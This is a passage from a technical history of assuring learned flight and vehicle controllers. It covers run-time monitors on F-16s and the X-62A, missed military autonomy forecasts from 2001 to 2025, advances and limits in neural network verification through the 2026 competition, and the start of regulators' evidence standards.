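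By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. In 2016, for example, it recovered an aircraft over Arizona after its student pilot passed out. The F-35 received the system in 2019, about seven years earlier than planned, which is rare for assurance technology.

Much of the development went into avoiding unnecessary interventions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made it wait until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. It could wait that long because they knew the aircraft's behaviour well enough to calculate the recovery path accurately.

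The record shows that a monitor can be used routinely in a dangerous job, and that it can work without information about how the controller makes decisions. The controllers in this case were pilots, whose brains, like neural networks, can't be verified against a specification. The record is weaker evidence about neural networks, which may fail more often than trained pilots and so depend more on the monitor.

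In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published the general design as a standard, F3269, for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for conventional assurance. A 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft and adopted the term "run-time assurance". The standard separates the complex function from the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, so that developers can concentrate their assurance work on the parts that have to be trusted. It gives developers and regulators a common design to discuss, but developers still have to persuade the regulator that their own monitor and backup are adequate.

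### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The Air Force has since let learned controllers fly a full-sized fighter. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 with extra computers for experimental flight software. If the software exceeds preset limits, the aircraft disconnects it and returns to its normal controls, and safety pilots on board can do the same by hand. In December 2022, AI software flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, and some of that software had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulated combat.

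In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI software flew it. The Air Force later planned to add a radar to the aircraft for more complex tests.

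The learned software was allowed to do much more on these flights than in the F-15 experiments. But it learned only on the ground, so the project avoided the hardest part of the earlier one, which was learning in flight. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, a pace that would be very difficult to combine with airliner certification. It was possible on the X-62A because a conventional controller and two people were ready to take over.

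### When there is no safe fallback

A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. Height above the ground is easy to measure, but the load on an aircraft's structure is harder. The F-15 team tried to put a model of structural loads on board as a second safety monitor, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. Engineers in the control room watched the loads instead, and the team later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway. Other goals, such as choosing sensible tactics, have no agreed measure, so a monitor on the X-62A can prevent a collision but can't check the software's tactics.

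The backup also has to work in the situation that triggers the switch to it. On the F-15 this was easy to arrange, because the damage was simulated. When the limiter disconnected the network, the frozen tail surface worked again and the pilot had an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, the conventional controller might be unable to fly the aircraft, leaving nothing safe to switch to. Monitors therefore help least in the emergencies for which NASA wanted a learning controller.

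## Military timetables for unmanned vehicles, 2001 to 2025

While NASA was preparing to fly its learning controllers, American military planners were setting target dates for unmanned vehicles. Their forecasts were the most precisely dated of the period, and most of the dates were missed. Most of the planners also assumed that once a vehicle worked, showing that it was safe would be straightforward. That assumption was wrong, but it explains only some of the missed dates.

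### The drone roadmap of 2001

The Office of the Secretary of Defense published the Pentagon's first drone roadmap, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025*, in 2001. At the time the armed forces had 90 drones in the field, which they used mainly for reconnaissance.

The planners worked out most of their dates by extrapolation. They extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 12 to 18 months, to 2025. They drew similar trends for engines, sensors and radio links, then looked up when each trend would reach the level a task required. For example, finding sea mines in a drone's video would take an hour on a 500 MHz processor. A processor 3,600 times as fast could do it in a second, and the planners expected one in 2016. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s at a few gigahertz, far below the 1,800 gigahertz needed for the one-second search.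 Manufacturers kept improving chips by putting more processors on each one, but that speeds up only work that a program can split among them.

The Air Force Research Laboratory had defined ten levels of autonomy, from remote guidance at level 1 to fully autonomous swarms at level 10. Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that could take off, fly and land by itself, was between levels 2 and 3. The Air Force planned to demonstrate level 6, at which a group of drones revises its tactics together, by 2007, and level 8 by 2013. The Navy's goal was level 7 by 2008. The planners presented these levels as a trend over time, like processor speed, but the scale only ranks abilities, so the step from 7 to 8 need not be as easy as the step from 2 to 3.

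The dates were also for demonstrations. The planners estimated that a system usually entered service 15 years after its laboratory demonstration and was then improved for another ten, so the roadmap covered 25 years. By that estimate, drones at level 6 would have entered service in about 2022 and drones at level 8 in about 2028.

The planners expected software to make flying safer. They wrote that its performance, unlike a pilot's, is "guaranteed to be repeatable" in the same circumstances, so engineers could correct it after each accident until losses from human error fell almost to zero. In 1999, Remote Agent had already failed because of a small difference in timing after passing its tests. The roadmap's four "key issues" were system architecture, access to civilian airspace, treaties and the division of responsibilities within the Pentagon, and did not include verifying autonomy.

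Later editions made bolder forecasts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) predicted that the military would "probably" be operating combat drones the size of an F-16 by 2012. The 2005 edition predicted that unmanned aircraft would replace the F-15 and F-16 between 2020 and 2025, and the newer F-22 by 2030. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), the roadmap's planners again relied on Moore's law, arguing that computers would match the brain's processing speed in 2015 and that a drone would acquire a fighter pilot's training in a download lasting seconds.

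### Ground vehicles to 2025

The Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, when it could expect useful unmanned ground vehicles. In the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a committee answered by describing four imaginary ones:

| Vehicle | Task | Technology ready |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Explores buildings and tunnels by remote control | 2005 |
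| Donkey | Carries supplies, following soldiers or another vehicle | 2009 |
| Wingman | Accompanies a crewed vehicle and carries out missions by itself | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | Finds and attacks targets as part of a networked team | 2025 |

"Ready" meant that the components had worked in a realistic environment. The committee thought improving and testing the software would add at least three years before a vehicle could enter service. An Army task force, on which the committee's chair and three other members had served, was more hopeful. It concluded that follower vehicles could join Future Combat Systems, the Army's planned family of networked vehicles, by 2009, and networked autonomous vehicles by 2025.

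The National Research Council committee called its dates optimistic. It set them "from a pure engineering perspective" and assumed that researchers would fill every gap in the technology on time, including the risky ones. If a vehicle depends on ten independent advances, each with a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The committee also thought total autonomy unlikely "even in the far term" and advised the Army not to aim for it.

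Unlike the drone planners, the committee did not take assurance for granted. It listed adaptive algorithms among the hardest software to specify and verify, found no standard way to validate a system that changes its behaviour, and warned that this might determine the whole timetable. Ordinary testing also lacked an agreed measure of how well a vehicle drove itself across country, so developers could not tell whether they were using the best available algorithms.

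### The goals set by Congress

In the defence authorisation act for 2001, the U.S. Congress set a goal that one-third of the aircraft in the "deep strike" fleet, which attacks heavily defended targets far inside enemy territory, should be unmanned by 2010. One-third of ground combat vehicles were to be unmanned by 2015.

Remotely controlled vehicles counted as unmanned, so the military could have met both goals without any autonomy. The deep-strike fleet was defined as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working air defences. Ground combat vehicles meant those the Army bought through Future Combat Systems. The Army cancelled that programme in 2009 before buying any of its planned tanks or troop carriers, so by 2015 the fleet Congress had in mind did not exist.

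### What the military had by each date

| Date | Goal or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2008 | Demonstrate autonomy at levels 6 and 7 | In 2005 two X-45A test aircraft divided up targets in a simulated attack, which is close to level 6 |
| 2009 | Follower vehicles | The Army showed a convoy of driverless trucks at a Texas base in 2014 and was still developing prototypes ten years later |
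| 2010 | One-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | None known; the remaining fleet was 20 crewed B-2s |
| 2012 | F-16-size combat drones in operation | The Navy was testing one design, the X-47B |
| 2013 | Demonstrate autonomy at level 8 | An X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier, but it flew alone |
| 2015 | One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | Far short |
| 2025 | Networked autonomous ground vehicles | Not in service |

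Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, called the 2015 goal "pretty aggressive" and conceded that it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

Remote-controlled machines did much better. The Army sent thousands of ground robots to Afghanistan, many of them to deal with roadside bombs. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2015* (2015) reports that about 800 were destroyed in combat, each in place of a soldier who might have been killed or injured. The drone planners had expected the military to own 290 drones by 2010, but it had several thousand, most of them small models that soldiers launch by hand. FlightGlobal reported in 2010 that pilots on the ground were still actively flying the Predator and Reaper, the military's best-known armed drones. The planners had greatly underestimated how many drones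 the military would use and overestimated how independent they would be. Remote control let the military expand its fleet without solving the assurance problem, because a person at the controls can make up for untrusted software.

The U.S. Army's *Army looks toward fully autonomous tactical vehicle* (2015) treated autonomous vehicles as a future goal, to be reached in three phases beginning with driver assistance. In Nextgov's *Army secretary wants robot vehicles on the battlefield by 2028* (2018), Army Secretary Mark Esper said he aimed to begin fielding autonomous, "and certainly semi-autonomous", fighting vehicles by 2028. The general responsible for the Army's next combat vehicles was more careful. He told Breaking Defense (2018) that soldiers would try out prototypes in 2020, 2022 and 2024, but declined to commit to a date for service. The Army halted its main robotic combat vehicle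 programme in 2025.

The first two prototypes of the Air Force's planned unmanned wingmen flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force intends these aircraft to accompany crewed fighters, whereas the 2005 roadmap had forecast that unmanned aircraft would replace them.

### Seeing the ground

Perception was the first obstacle for ground vehicles. In 2002 the National Research Council committee named it as the Army's top priority and a potential "showstopper". Vehicles could barely cope with rough tracks and were especially poor at detecting ditches and holes. Nobody had evaluated their off-road perception at night, in bad weather or on unknown terrain.

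A faster vehicle must detect a ditch from farther away to stop in time, and less of the ditch is visible from there. A sensor 2 metres above the ground, looking across a ditch 1 metre wide, sees only the top of the far wall. At 40 km/h, the speed the committee wanted for Donkey, a vehicle braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. From that distance, the visible strip of wall is about 10 centimetres high. At Wingman's 100 km/h, the stopping distance is about 129 metres and the strip is less than 2 centimetres high, so grass could easily hide it.

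Computing power arrived earlier than forecast, but the software that interprets sensor data took much longer. The committee cited an estimate that average human driving requires about a trillion computations per second, which computers would reach in 2011. Graphics processors reached that speed in about 2008. Yet the first taxi service to carry the general public with nobody at the wheel opened only in 2020, on mapped streets in Arizona.

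### Cancelled programmes and reluctant users

Several dates depended on programmes that were later cancelled. The Pentagon ended its joint combat-drone programme in 2006, a year after the successful X-45A demonstration. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, proposed cancelling the Future Combat Systems vehicles, arguing that their design did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Neither decision shows whether autonomous software could be verified.

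The 2002 committee also found that the Army's combat users doubted the benefits of unmanned vehicles and had not written usable requirements for them. It thought their doubts reasonable because, without better technology, each robot might need four or more people to operate and maintain it.

Air Force leaders were sceptical about replacing pilots. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman told a seminar in 2005 that if an aircraft was big enough to hold a person, the service's analysis favoured putting one in it. Secure radio links to control the aircraft and its weapons cost about as much as removing the cockpit saved. General John Jumper, then the Air Force's chief of staff, would not give drones the air-to-air role until they matched the quality of his pilots. In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the service's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, proposed teams of people and machines "rather than attempting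 to design the airman out of the equation". This was partly a judgement about what machines could do, so it is hard to separate the effects of doctrine and technology.

### "Technology Horizons" and verification

Military planners began to treat assurance as a main obstacle in 2010, when Werner Dahm released "Technology Horizons", his research agenda for the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2010) counts it as the latest of six Air Force technology forecasts since 1945. Mayer (2010), in *Chief Scientist describes future technology*, quotes Dahm as saying that humans would "absolutely not" still be more capable than machines by 2030.

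Dahm argued, according to the U.S. Air Force's summary, that developers could already build highly autonomous systems but could not get them certified. Such a system can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only a negligible fraction of them. These systems were, in the Air Force's words, "inherently unverifiable by today's methods", so only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified. Dahm also warned that an adversary might gain an advantage by skipping certification, which shows that the limit depended partly on how much risk a military was willing to accept.

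The 2001 planners expected autonomy to arrive once processors were fast enough, whereas Dahm expected the delay to come after that, from the difficulty of certifying it. The history of these vehicles gives his explanation only limited support. No strike drone or combat vehicle on the timetables reached a finished design and then failed solely because nobody could certify it. Lack of assurance may have had an effect earlier, by discouraging the services from paying for autonomy they did not expect to be allowed to use, but programme histories rarely record such decisions.

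Later policy and reviews are consistent with Dahm's view of the problem. In November 2012 the Pentagon required rigorous verification and validation, along with realistic testing, for autonomous weapons, but the policy did not provide the methods. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), a National Academies committee found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Safety pilots backed up the run-time monitors on the X-62A, but an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to do this.

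## Verifying neural networks, 2010 to 2026

A safety pilot can take over from a faulty neural network, and so can a run-time monitor with a good backup. Where neither is available, engineers need evidence about the network itself. In 2000 specialists thought formal analysis of trained networks was intractable or depended on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers have since proved properties of networks with millions of weights, sometimes in seconds. But these properties are usually much narrower than what users want to know.

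### Small proofs and adversarial examples

The first automatic proofs covered tiny networks. Around 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella worked with networks whose units each applied a smooth curve to their input. They replaced the curve with straight segments that a general-purpose logic solver could handle. If the solver found an input that broke the required property only because of this approximation, they made the approximation finer and tried again. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the approach could handle at most 20 hidden units, the units between a network's inputs and its outputs.

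In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that slight changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and this weakness made proof more attractive.

Small changes to an input can have a large effect because a network adds up so many of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and a unit multiplies each one by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. An attacker can raise every number that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and lower the rest by the same amount. This raises the total by 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or about 1.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.02.

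Random testing rarely finds adversarial examples. Attackers find them by calculating whether to raise or lower each number in the input, changing the numbers slightly, and repeating the process. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

The discovery also gave researchers a property they could define precisely, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if no change to the image up to a given size alters the network's answer. Researchers can apply this definition to any classifier without having to specify what a cat, for example, looks like.

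### How a proof works

Many modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each unit separately, much as Astrée did for the variables in Airbus's software. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and so cannot both output 1.

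The engineer can recover this fact by splitting the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Splitting can take a great deal of computation. A unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative, so the unit could be on or off. With n undecided units there are 2^n combinations of states, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Some combinations are impossible, such as both units being on in the example, but a solver may have to do a lot of work to rule them out.

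No method is likely to avoid this problem for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the task is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C)) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, so the network needs only one ReLU per condition. A tool that could verify every network quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

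### Reluplex and collision avoidance

The worst case need not be typical. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a tool that splits units into their on and off cases as rarely as possible. It searches for an input that breaks the property, temporarily letting units violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs these units one by one, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

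They tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five networks, each with 300 ReLUs, could replace the table and took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had checked the earlier design in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulating a network cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

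The table shows some of the results. Running times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well enough if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
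| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Each version proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| The advice is never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Ran out of time on the one network tested | Not applicable |
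| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

Checking the first property took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations that each network could in theory require.

The failure after "weak left" was a real fault, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The failure on 35 networks came from a mistaken requirement. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and this turned out to be acceptable.

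### Bounding first, splitting later

Later tools first calculate quick bounds and split only if those are too loose. They improve on intervals by using straight lines. In the first example, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 for x between −1 and 1, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x terms and leaves 1, which proves that y is at most 1. This works without any splitting because the lines preserve the connection between the two units. In a larger network, the tool carries such lines from layer to layer, a method called linear bound propagation.

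Bounding each unit with lines is not always enough to prove a true claim. Suppose the output is instead y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), with x in the same range. Its true maximum is 0.5, and the engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. Because the network subtracts the second unit, bounding y from above requires a line that never rises above that unit. Any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 works. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, and the best slope, 1/4, gives 0.75, which is still too high to prove the claim.

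The tool now splits the first unit. If x is negative or zero, both units output 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, the first unit outputs exactly x, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This one split proves the property, even though the second unit remains undecided. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes with the kind of optimisation used to train neural networks, and runs its calculations in parallel on graphics processors. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounding methods had by then worked on networks with up to a million units in more than thirty layers.

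### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools and 24 main sets. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

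The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It solved every problem about tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, which made up almost a third of the total, and 91% of the rest.

The ACAS Xu problems show how much faster the tools have become. Reluplex proved the first property on 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours for each. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, since Reluplex did not use graphics processors.

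These are the winner's results on eight of the sets:

| Network and task | Weights and other parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, rules for advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor controller, stability | 275 | About 30 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers, robustness | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
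| Image classifiers with 100 categories, robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier, robustness | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, robustness | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, robustness | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable, robustness | Not stated | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

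The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder to verify. None of the thirteen tools proved any robustness property of the traffic sign classifiers, and most of those properties were false.

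The share solved also depends on the choice of problems. Researchers, many of them developers of competing tools, propose the problem sets, and the entrants vote on which ones count as main sets. Some proposers leave out easy cases, and the last set in the table deliberately includes cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The 94% therefore does not mean that a tool could verify 94% of the networks companies use.

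Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the provable classifiers, which sorted images into ten categories, was correct on 83.5% of its test images and provably correct on 66% under changes of up to 2/255. A version of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 was right on only 57% of unaltered images and provably robust on 35%.

AI has begun to speed up verifier development. Anthropic's coding agent, working with researchers at Stony Brook University, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without an incorrect result.

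Memory also limits network size, because standard bounding programs must fit their calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors. The programs can then handle larger networks, but loose bounds do not become tighter.

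### Errors in the verifiers

Unlike proof assistants, most neural network verifiers have no small trusted kernel, so their users have to trust a large and complicated program.

Trust in neural network verifiers has sometimes been misplaced. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks would miss. A verifier that reports a proof despite such a counterexample is wrong. The benchmark's 206 problems of this kind exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

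In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blamed a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous and much harder to notice than invalid counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the network on them.

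In that competition, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 of the vision transformer properties, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have had a better method for these networks, but the result is hard to judge. The designers of the set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warned that it might not reveal unsound tools.

Even a correct verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed program, because verifiers usually treat a network as exact mathematics, while computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 10^16 + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets the right answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the exact network is the wrong thing to verify, since the deployed program may add numbers in a different order or at a different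 precision.

Engineers could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Ordinary software verifiers can do this in principle, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that they do not scale well to large networks. Rounding matters most when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin, and may not matter for a controller whose output is far from its safety limit.

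The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would reduce the need to trust the verifiers, as such checking already does for ordinary software.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In a transformer, a process called attention sets how strongly each word influences the others by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

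If two such quantities, q and k, each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k, so a verifier can use either as an upper bound. When both are 0.5, the bound is 0.5 but the true product is 0.25. Using the smaller of q and k at each point would generally be more accurate but would reintroduce the need for splitting. A transformer performs huge numbers of these multiplications, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

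In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reduced the errors by blending the two bounds and searching for the best mixture. They tested ten models, with one to six layers, that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and allowed changes to the numerical representation of a single word. On the six-layer models, their method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous method could. They still say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

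Attention then uses a function called softmax to convert its scores into proportions that add up to 1. Raising one score lowers every other proportion, so a verifier loses accuracy if it treats the proportions separately. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a fast way to calculate the exact bound for this step when the verifier knows only the range of each score. For a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images that they could prove robust to changes of 0.03 rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

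These models are tiny by the standards of modern AI. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16. A language model also produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a whole answer would therefore have to cover a rapidly growing number of possible continuations.

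Some researchers are looking for a way around the size problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to simpler abstract machines that formal language theory already describes. As of December 2026, nobody had proved a general safety property of a leading language model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size but doesn't give certainty. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when a large majority of the copies agree.

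In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how large a change to the image can be without altering the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values.

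For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the network gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies. By the arithmetic that Littlewood and Strigini used for software tests, this gives 99% confidence that p is at least 0.9954. Φ⁻¹(0.9954) is about 2.6, so the image is safe against changes up to 0.65. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one of the 3,072 numbers in a small image by 0.65, or all of them by about 3/255 each.

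The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. But the guarantee applies only to the majority answer, not to the original network, and a system that uses it has to run the network many times for every image. Adding more noise increases the guaranteed distance but hides more of the image, which reduces accuracy. There is also a small chance that the sample was misleading and the guarantee is false.

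Other statistical methods make similar trade-offs. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction on networks too large for full proof. The resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability. For language models, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to set rigorous limits on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, which earlier work had only estimated. Such a limit is useful only for the prompts it covers, so a low probability of harmful answers to typical questions gives little assurance against a user who searches for a question that produces one.

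### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Even with larger and faster verifiers, engineers would still lack a specification for many of the tasks they give to neural networks. Proving that a car's vision system recognises pedestrians, for example, would require a mathematical definition of which possible images contain a pedestrian. Carmakers use neural networks for this task largely because nobody knows how to write that definition as a program.

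Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. A proof of local robustness shows that the network gives the same answer for nearly identical images, but it does not cover other photographs of pedestrians. If the network misclassifies the original image, the proof shows only that it misclassifies the nearly identical ones in the same way.

The permitted changes are often very small. One set of problems in the competition represents the movement of a robot's camera indoors, typically by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving car travels much farther than this between frames. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The problems let each pixel vary separately, so some of the counterexamples may be images that no real movement would produce.

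Researchers have tried to state more meaningful properties. Another set requires the network to keep detecting the same object in a slightly altered picture, with at least one correctly labelled box around it. The winner proved 66 of these 72 properties. Such properties are closer to what a carmaker needs, but each still begins with one labelled picture.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the possible images. This network generates a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Researchers can then check whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a given range of these inputs. The property now refers to a physical quantity, the distance to the vehicle. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it excludes fog if the generator never produces a vehicle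 in fog. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might eventually offer another way to connect a network's calculations to things like pedestrians.

### Where narrow properties are enough

Many controllers do not need such a definition, because their inputs are already physical quantities. The distance and speed of another aircraft are numbers, so engineers can write "never advise 'clear of conflict' in this region" as a set of inequalities. ACAS Xu also had a lookup table that defined the intended advice. Some industrial networks are similar, such as the ones Collins Aerospace supplied, which estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Their requirements included keeping the estimate within a certain range for certain readings. Seven of the tools solved all 62 problems.

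Proofs about controllers can also cover every state within set limits, not just those near a few test points. For the quadrotor in the table, researchers trained a Lyapunov function along with the controller, and the verifier checked whether the two met the stability conditions throughout chosen regions.

This is the best answer to the complaint that verifiers prove only trivial properties. For a small controller with measurable inputs, a few inequalities may express most of what safety requires. But the quadrotor proofs rely on a model of how the aircraft moves, and that model was itself a small neural network trained to approximate the physics. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could invalidate the conclusion. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved rules about individual pieces of advice but left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision.

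Each of these proofs applies to one fixed set of weights, so a controller that keeps learning needs a new proof after each update. Rechecking a small network can take two seconds on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for occasional updates on the ground. The network on NASA's F-15 could change its weights 80 times a second, which would have left about 12 milliseconds for each proof.

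## What regulators came to accept, 2016 to 2026

Regulators have approved some learned systems without any proof about the networks inside them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let software diagnose an eye disease without a doctor, and by 2026 several governments had let cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Aviation authorities were still waiting in 2026 for their first industry standard on machine learning. Authorities in these fields accepted different kinds of evidence, largely because some kinds of failure are much easier to count than others.

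### How many miles would be enough

The simplest evidence that a self-driving car is safe is a long distance driven without a serious crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that distance would have to be to show that the car beats the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The arithmetic is the same as Littlewood and Strigini's for software tests, with miles in place of tests. If a fleet has F deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without one is almost exactly e^(−nF). For 95% confidence that its rate is below F, this chance has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/F miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

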